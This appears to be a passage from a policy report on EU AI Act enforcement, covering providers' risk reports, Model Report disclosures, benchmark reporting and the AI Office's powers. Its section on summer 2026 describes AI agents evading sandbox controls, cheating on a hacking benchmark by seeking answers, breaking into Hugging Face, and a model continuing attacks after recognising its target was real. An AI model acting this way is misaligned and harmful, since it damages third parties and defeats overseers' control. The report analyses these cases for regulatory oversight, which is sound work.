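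In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in a report for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

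METR called the review "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The internal version was still useful because it included examples, missing from the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

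If limited capability is the main reason a model is safe, the argument for safety weakens as models become more capable, even if nothing else goes wrong. Consistent with this, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports.

Anthropic's assessments of automated AI research show the same difficulty. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. By August, the company's best task-based tests were saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

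Better capability tests would solve only part of the problem of assessing misalignment risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on those benchmarks. A good alignment score is therefore a poor substitute for a low capability score.

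### Can a provider put a number on the risk?

Some researchers try to quantify every step from capability to harm. They tell experts how a model performs on a benchmark, ask how much a model that good would help an attacker at each stage, and combine the answers. The non-profit SaferAI has built risk models this way for cyberattacks, with estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts, their chances of success and the damage.

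The main advantage of giving a separate figure for each part of a risk estimate is that readers can dispute a particular one. If a provider reports only that a risk is "low", the AI Office cannot tell whether the provider expects few attackers, strong safeguards or little damage. If the provider writes that it expects 300 groups of attackers, a police analyst can point out that the real number is closer to 1,000.

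The main weakness is that much of the final figure comes from judgement. In the hypothetical chain, if the three figures that change with the model were each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the expected damage could be as low as about €17 million or as high as about €1.1 billion. The lower figure is less than the €40 million expected without the model, so the estimate would not establish that the model increases expected damage.

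Experts also predicted uplift poorly in the one large trial that tested their judgement. Before the laboratory study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that access to the models would raise the completion rate for the core tasks from 12% to 27%. The actual rate was around 6% both with and without access, with no detectable difference. A risk model based on those predictions would have overstated both how often beginners succeed and how much the models help them. Forecasts for a newer model could just as easily be too low.

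Cotra goes further, arguing that it is hard to confidently limit the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months. The numerical approach seems much better suited to cybercrime, where past incidents provide figures for attempts and damage, than to loss of control, where a provider would have to invent most of the inputs. For loss of control, a precise percentage could be more misleading than a word such as "low" with reasons given.

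Even a good estimate of average damage can hide the difference between frequent small losses and a rare disaster. Forty break-ins that cost €1 million each and a one-in-10,000 chance of a €400 billion disaster both have an expected cost of €40 million. Companies can insure against the break-ins and recover from them, but a disaster on that scale might be irreversible. Providers should therefore report probability and severity separately, which Measure 3.4 allows, and explain which of the two their evaluations helped them estimate.

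## What have providers disclosed so far?

Model Reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders have to judge providers by what they choose to publish, mainly system cards and broader risk reports. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have published a Model Report or a document it identifies as the public summary under Measure 10.2. The leading US companies publish long accounts of their tests, but several other developers, including the French company Mistral AI, publish almost nothing about dangerous capabilities.

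A provider might have published a Measure 10.2 summary that is hard to find. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL reports that its researchers needed a lot of manual work to find even Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries of training content, a separate document that the Act requires. A system card might also count as the Measure 10.2 summary, since the Code does not prescribe a title. A test missing from a system card may still appear in the Model Report.

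### What companies publish about their testing

Many companies had already written about the topics in the Code before it was final. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with public documents from more than a dozen companies in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters were mostly building on existing practice. The study did not try to assess compliance, and the passages are weak evidence of it because they may be promises about future models rather than accounts of tests.

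In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compared eight companies' disclosures about individual models with the Code's appendices on elicitation and external testing. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) repeated the comparison for nine companies and newer models, using public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Elicitation, November 2025 | Elicitation, June 2026 | Outside testing before release, November 2025 | Outside testing before release, June 2026 |
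|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Described | Described | Two named testers | One named tester |
| OpenAI | Described | Described | Nine named testers | At least five named testers |
| Google DeepMind | Described | Described | Unnamed testers | Three named testers |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Described | Not mentioned | Eight named testers |
| xAI | Not mentioned | One technique | Unnamed testers | Not specified |
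| Z.ai | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | One named tester | None |
| DeepSeek | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Mistral AI | Not covered | Not mentioned | Not covered | Not mentioned |

Meta improved the most. It disclosed nothing about the tools or number of attempts it allowed for Llama 4, but explained both for its newer model, Muse Spark. The only technique xAI disclosed for Grok 4.1 was testing a version without safeguards, which doesn't show what tools or how many attempts it allowed.

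Outside testers' access looks short by the Code's standard. For both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks. That is at most 15 business days, compared with 20 in the Code's example. Google DeepMind gave one tester between three and five weeks with the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Companies also control much of what the public learns from these tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, external testers worked on GPT-5 under non-disclosure agreements and needed approval to publish results from before the release, but could publish freely about tests on the released model. OpenAI checked its summaries with the testers for accuracy but had the final say over the system card. Google DeepMind has similar control over its model cards. The external testing section of a system card is therefore usually the company's account of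 somebody else's work, and the AI Office should prefer the testers' own reports when it can get them.

As of June 2026, none of the nine companies had disclosed that independent experts had checked its own evaluations of its flagship model. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest, but they examine the company's overall argument, not the system card for one model. None of the companies had reported a human uplift trial on its flagship either, though leaving one out does not in itself break the Code. Anthropic had run two such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts worked out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, but none for Opus 4.7. It may have seen little benefit in another trial because it considered Opus 4.7 less capable than Claude Mythos Preview.

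### Which risks are missing?

Not every signatory's system card covers all four of the Code's specified risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests related to all four. OpenAI reported detailed tests of biology, hacking and misalignment for GPT-5.5, but no tests of harmful manipulation.

OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, in April 2025, saying it would handle the issue through its usage policies and other measures instead. That explains the gap in the system card, but the Model Report would still need to cover manipulation, because the Code requires providers to assess it regardless of what their own frameworks cover.

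Google DeepMind ran an experiment in which people talked to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an odds ratio of up to 3.6 for changes in belief, compared with a baseline that did not use AI. If 20% of people changed their minds under the baseline, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% did so after talking to the model. The company concluded that this was below its alert threshold, since Gemini 3 Pro had produced the same figure. Publishing the figure lets readers assess that conclusion, which they can't do when a company publishes nothing on the subject.

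The Institute found no dangerous-capability results for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Mistral has signed the Code, so the lack of results for its model is the most relevant to the AI Office. Mistral may have tested the model privately, or may not consider it to have systemic risk. The public cannot tell which, partly because the Commission has not published its list of models with systemic risk.

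### One benchmark in two documents

Anthropic and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that releases its models' parameters, both reported results on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can find or reproduce vulnerabilities in real software. For each item in Measure 7.3, the table shows what the Future of Life Institute recorded from the two companies' documents, both from the first half of 2026. A dash means only that the Institute did not record the item.

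| Measure 7.3 item | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Z.ai, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2% |
| How the company ran the test | Default settings, without extended thinking | — |
| Tests and tasks | 1,507 tasks, each to reproduce a specific vulnerability | Finding vulnerabilities in open-source software |
| Scoring | Average success with one attempt per task | — |
| Elicitation | A tool for reasoning between steps, and updated settings in the test software | — |
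| Human baseline | — | — |
| Other versions | Claude Opus 4.6 | — |
| Other settings | — | — |
| Samples of inputs and outputs | — | — |
| Testers' access | AISI tested a pre-release version on other cyber tasks, for an unspecified time | No outside testing |

Z.ai presented its score as a measure of performance, not as part of a risk assessment, so the Institute had little reason to record its settings. That difference in purpose matters more than the number of dashes. A company that reports 43.2% to show progress has no reason to ask whether a criminal with better tools could reach 60%. If GLM-5 has systemic risk, its open licence does not exempt Z.ai from considering that possibility.

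Anthropic's entry is much fuller, but it leaves open whether the company's experiment with reducing the model's hacking abilities during training worked. A score similar to Opus 4.6's could mean that it did, or that the abilities are still there and a little fine-tuning would bring them back. The Institute's list of Anthropic's elicitation methods does not include fine-tuning.

Even scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic used 35 tasks with ten trials each and reported an average success rate of 96%. Meta reported results for between one and 30 attempts and let Muse Spark submit up to 100 answers per challenge. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found the same problem in September, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models within about a week. The companies often tested different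 things, and used different versions, tools or settings when they reported the same benchmark.

### What a reporting checklist reveals

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test addresses, the test's construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and interpretation. For example, a report should give the number of questions, the exact model version, the uncertainty in the score, and the safeguards active during the test. Developers can use the standard as a checklist when writing a report, and outsiders can use it to judge one.

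In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025. Two analysts usually assessed each test independently. All three authors then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

| Model | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one laboratory protocol test, but 8 of 22 on long-form biology questions |
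| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests. Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one test, so companies could improve a good deal just by copying one another.

No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific findings that would prove its conclusion wrong. The Code requires close equivalents of all three in a Model Report, so the AI Office should receive much of what the public reports lacked if signatories comply.

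The Gemini report shows how leaving out human scores can change a reader's impression. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

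McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, and the criteria leave room for judgement, so small differences between the reports mean little. The comparison is more than a year old and covers companies chosen because they disclosed a lot. More recent system cards contain some of the details covered by STREAM's criteria. For example, OpenAI disclosed the number of protocols and questions in one biology test of GPT-5.5, along with a baseline from 12 people with PhDs.

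STREAM's first version leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and every risk outside chemistry and biology. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a more general way to present evaluation results. The AI Office could get similar consistency sooner by asking signatories to attach a short standard table, based on the items in Measure 7.3, to every result.

### Late reports, missing assessments and changed tests

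Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its first, short model card about three weeks later. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues examined is dated 27 June. Google explained the delay by saying that the early version was experimental. That would probably not justify a delay under the Code today, because the Model Report is due when a model reaches the market, whatever the company calls the release.

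OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after it had begun using the model widely inside the company. Meta reported that its outside testing came before wide internal use. The order matters for loss-of-control risk because a model that writes code inside the company could do damage before anyone else can use it.

In September 2026, a campaign group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The group believes the omission may have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*), but this is an allegation, not a finding by a regulator. The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators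 by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The Code's requirement for a public summary is looser, so for now California's law may give Europeans more information about some models than EU rules do.

The version of a test that a provider uses can unintentionally hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI reported its results, so OpenAI could not have warned readers that it had departed from it. OpenAI did clearly explain how it had changed another test,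 ProtocolQA.

Outside testing may also have become harder since the Institute collected its evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The Code allows signatories to use other testers, but AISI was the only outside tester the Institute named for Claude Opus 4.7, and few other organisations have comparable experience.

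### Are companies becoming more open?

The two main indexes suggest that providers are becoming less open, but neither cleanly measures disclosure about evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of models in use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, which explains part of the fall.

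Companies' willingness to take part may also affect the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. The index covers models such as o3 and Grok 3, released before the Act's duties began. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* states that xAI shared no information about its model's risks or how it reduced them. xAI has since published some results for Grok 4.1, though one Future of Life Institute reviewer still found "gaping holes".

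The Institute's grades for risk assessment also fell for several companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a B in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and a C+ in July 2026. Google DeepMind stayed at C+, Meta rose from D to D+, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell to F. The grades are hard to compare because reviewers weigh the evidence as they see fit, the panel had changed slightly, and the models were different. The underlying record of what each company disclosed is more useful. It shows that more companies described elicitation than in 2025, but that there were fewer uplift trials.

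### Why companies withhold results

The strongest reason for withholding details of a test is misuse, since some answer keys are dangerous. But this rarely justifies hiding everything about the test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described one private benchmark only as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps to make them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example with the dangerous parts removed, which OpenAI has done before.

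Security precautions can also weaken a test. Meta ran sensitive chemical and biological evaluations of Muse Spark on isolated computers without external tools, and described the result as a lower bound. The precaution is reasonable, but an attacker would not face the same restriction.

Companies also worry about contamination, which is a good reason to keep most questions private. Publishing a single example does little harm, and publishing the scores, the number of attempts and the grading method gives away none of the answers.

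Commercial confidentiality is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI requires approval to publish pre-release test results, to protect confidential information, and some government testers also prefer to keep their full findings private. Programmes that pay people to find weaknesses have similar rules. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) to work on five biology questions. Participants had to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential. This protects the safeguards while OpenAI repairs them, but it doesn't justify hiding whether anyone won the prize.

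A third party can check details that a company cannot safely publish. STREAM gives credit for withheld sensitive information if a third party confirms it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessments of the leading companies' safety and security practices. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

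## How can the AI Office check the results and act on them?

The AI Office can demand a provider's test records, run its own tests on the model, order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. As of early December 2026, it appears to have formally used only its power to request information. Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may follow within weeks.

### The powers and their conditions

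| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting information (Article 91) | To assess whether the provider complies | The documentation under Articles 53 and 55, and any other necessary information |
| Evaluating the model (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model with systemic risk | Access to the model |
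| Ordering measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a risk also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fines (Article 101) | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or fails to comply with any of the requests above | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

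The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request for information to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and to warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For the hypothetical network intrusion test, the AI Office could ask for the records of all 500 attempts instead of five random samples. The provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

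If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model after consulting the AI Board. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also investigate systemic risks without assessing compliance, but only for models with systemic risk. The Commission's detailed rules on these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

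Under those rules, the European Commission can require access to the model's parameters, its source code and the servers that run it. It can ask for any access that the provider's own employees have, and for more. It can set a minimum speed for the model, so that the provider cannot make a test impractical by slowing it down. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's activity where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Otherwise, the provider could read the Commission's private test questions and train its next model on them.

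With this access, the AI Office could check for many measurement problems that outside evaluators often cannot. For example, it could rerun the 50 intrusion tasks with a higher token limit, or fine-tune the model to see whether it can score above 62%.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It normally selects them through an open call, but can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must take into account any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, with reasons, but has no veto.

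### Orders and fines

*Article 93* lets the European Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and authorised representatives in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55. The Commission therefore cannot use Article 93 to order better evaluations if a provider of a model with systemic risk has run poor ones. It can fine the provider, or it can evaluate the model itself and order the provider to reduce the risk if the results raise "serious and substantiated concern".

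The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Article 93 requires only that these orders be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall. The provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Because it needs that finding, it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule.

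The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent infringements. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. *Article 101* sets the same maximum for refusing to answer a request as for breaking the underlying rules, so a provider gains little by hiding a bad result. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments under the Code.

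Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The draft rules had allowed only 14 days, according to *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

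### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to support it, which means at least 31 of the 60.

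An alert puts a warning from independent specialists on record but does not oblige the Commission to act. If something later went wrong, the Commission would find it awkward to have ignored the warning. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on the panel's behalf.

Alerts could be especially useful for efficient models that fall below the computing threshold. Until the Commission classifies such a model as having systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate it only to check compliance. An alert could prompt the Commission to classify the model, which would allow a full investigation.

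### The first requests for information

The AI Office probably sent its first requests on 24 August, the date given by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, though reports disagree. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests were the Commission's first use of its new powers.

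The later dates probably refer to announcements. Forkast dates the requests to Saturday 29 August. Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September.

A Commission spokesman said there were more than 30 recipients, in the US, Europe and Asia, according to the regulatory news service MLex. The Commission has not published their names. Forkast lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, which is plausible, but the article is a weak source because its date is doubtful. The Commission lists only 21 signatories to the Code, so at least ten of the recipients had probably not signed it.

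The Commission has not published the questions either. Its spokesman said they mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler reports that the extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk covered Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models. The AI Office therefore very probably asked about evaluations, but the public does not know which results it requested. The clearest indication is Virkkunen's statement in October that the Office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

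The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request. The AI Act has no such category, and a provider that ignores a request under Article 91 risks a fine.

### The AI Office's capacity

The evaluation unit's 36 people have to read the answers from more than 30 companies, which is roughly one person per company before anyone runs a test. The wider AI Office is larger. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. How the Office uses its powers in the first months will shape whether providers take the Code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

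The Office gets some outside help from its lead scientific adviser and from contractors who are building tests for specific risks. It has also sought technical support for evaluating AI agents, according to the European Commission. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also advises the Commission department that includes the Office. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

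People outside the Office can supply information that no test would reveal. The European Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower channel for people who work with providers, and another for downstream companies that build on providers' models. An engineer could report, for example, that a provider had left a worrying result out of its Model Report. If a downstream company's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing the case.

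By its own account, the UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, nearly three times as many people as the AI Office's whole evaluation unit. It also has years of experience testing leading models before release.

| | AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 36 in the evaluation unit | More than 100 technical staff |
| Access to models | A legal right, with fines for refusal | By agreement with the company |
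| Usual timing | No evaluation under Article 92 reported so far | Often before release |
| Power to act on results | Orders and fines | None |

Companies can refuse to give AISI access, as Anthropic reportedly did twice in one month. The AI Office has a stronger right of access but far less practice in using it. It could narrow that gap fastest by hiring experienced evaluators as independent experts, although the best candidates will often have worked for the companies they would be testing.

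### What would evaluation reports have shown in summer 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had hacked other organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. These cases are a good test of how much a regulator can learn from evaluation reports, because the evaluations caused the harm.

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolated environments without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls, communicated through an unintended channel, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time, also took part.

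Many of the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. When agents got stuck, they looked for the answers elsewhere. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different failure. The company told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left the connection open. Three models then attacked real organisations, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 briefly suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was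 not. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

A good Model Report could have warned the AI Office that such models were capable of serious attacks. It could also have described any tendency to cheat that the provider had already noticed. But it would probably have missed the incidents themselves, for several reasons:

- **The score could hide the cheating.** OpenAI's grading software checked whether an agent had the right answer, not whether it had found the answer in the intended way. An agent that looked up the solution could therefore score as well as one that did the work.
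- **The description of the test could be wrong.** Anthropic would have reported in good faith that its test environment had no internet access. Neither the company nor its partner knew otherwise.
- **Random samples would almost certainly miss it.** Anthropic found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the six by random sampling, someone would have had to read about 55,000 runs.
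- **There might be no report at all.** A model that stays inside the company may never reach the point at which a Model Report is due.

The provider's own monitoring matters more here than the format of its report. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Anthropic found its own cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

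The AI Office heard about both cases from the companies. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that each company informed EU officials. The duty to report serious incidents should work this way, but it depends on the provider noticing the incident.

For future tests, the AI Office should ask how a provider checked that the environment was closed, who watches the agents while they run, and how quickly someone can stop them. It can request the full logs under Article 91. Its own evaluation under Article 92 could show whether a model still behaves this way, but could not reconstruct what happened in July. The Office would also have to contain the agents itself during that evaluation. Even AISI, which has far more experience than the Office, had to pause its riskiest cyber tests after its agents acted against real people.

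### The investigations reported for December

In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the incidents. It had decided that the documents they supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisation in the EU.

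On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening proceedings would be a formal step towards a possible fine, but it would not mean that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law, and the Commission could still close the case without a fine.

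### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents (Constantin, 2026). Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both companies' agents were taking part in tests, so the companies have a serious argument that the Act does not apply.

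Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act. The agents did reach the real world, but their accidental escape from a simulation does not fit that phrase well, because the Act uses it for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation.

The Commission might also argue that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. According to the Commission's 2024 answers on general-purpose models, a model can be placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The argument would be stronger for a coding agent that employees use every day than for a model that was only being tested.

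The Commission's case is strongest for models that were already on the market. The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when a model reaches the market, and the provider must then keep assessing its risks. If GPT-5.6 Sol was available in the EU in July, OpenAI would find it hard to describe the model's part in the attack as pre-market research. The case against Anthropic depends largely on whether the runs with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 took place before or after their release. In its account, Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April but does not date each run.

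The Commission could also focus on OpenAI's precautions instead of the experiment. Nemko Digital notes that providers must protect both a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. If the same weakness exposed a model already on the market, the research exemption would be much less relevant. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory fits the text of the exemption less well, especially for models that never left the company.

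Even if the Act applies, the Commission must show intent or negligence to impose a fine. Anthropic has acknowledged that checking all internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem. The Commission would probably cite such statements, but no regulator has yet decided whether either company was negligent.

### Too slow, or too intrusive?

Critics have a good case that enforcement is too slow. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, the specific requests came in October, and formal proceedings may not begin until January. By contrast, the agents took only days to get from their first stolen Hugging Face passwords to the platform's production systems.

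Some of the delay was unavoidable, since the Commission had no enforcement powers until 2 August and fining a company fairly takes time. But there is no public record of the AI Office using its faster tools, such as interim measures or its own evaluation. It may have judged them unnecessary, because both companies had stopped the tests in question and announced new safeguards. It may also have had too few evaluators, with 36, to use them. More staff would improve enforcement more than higher fines would, because a fine comes after the harm and depends on someone finding the evidence.

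In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. They warned that unclear and overlapping regulations could threaten Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

The cost argument is fairly weak for the largest providers, which should already have most of the documents the AI Office requests. It is stronger for small providers, because they need lawyers and engineers to answer the same kinds of questions and Article 101 sets no lower ceiling on their fines. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine is 30% of turnover, although the Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate.

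Trade secrets are the more serious concern. The law firm CMS described the access in the draft rules as "extensive", and the final version still includes access to a model's parameters and source code. Anyone who stole the parameters could run the model without its safeguards. If the Commission had also made the provider switch off its logging, the provider might not notice the theft.

The implementing regulation offers some protection. The Commission must assess outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see other companies' unredacted documents. They may not pass those documents on to their client.

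The regulation also limits access to what suits the purpose of the evaluation. The AI Office should therefore start with tests on the provider's own servers, which would be enough to rerun most benchmarks. It should ask for a copy of the parameters only if it can explain what those tests could not show.
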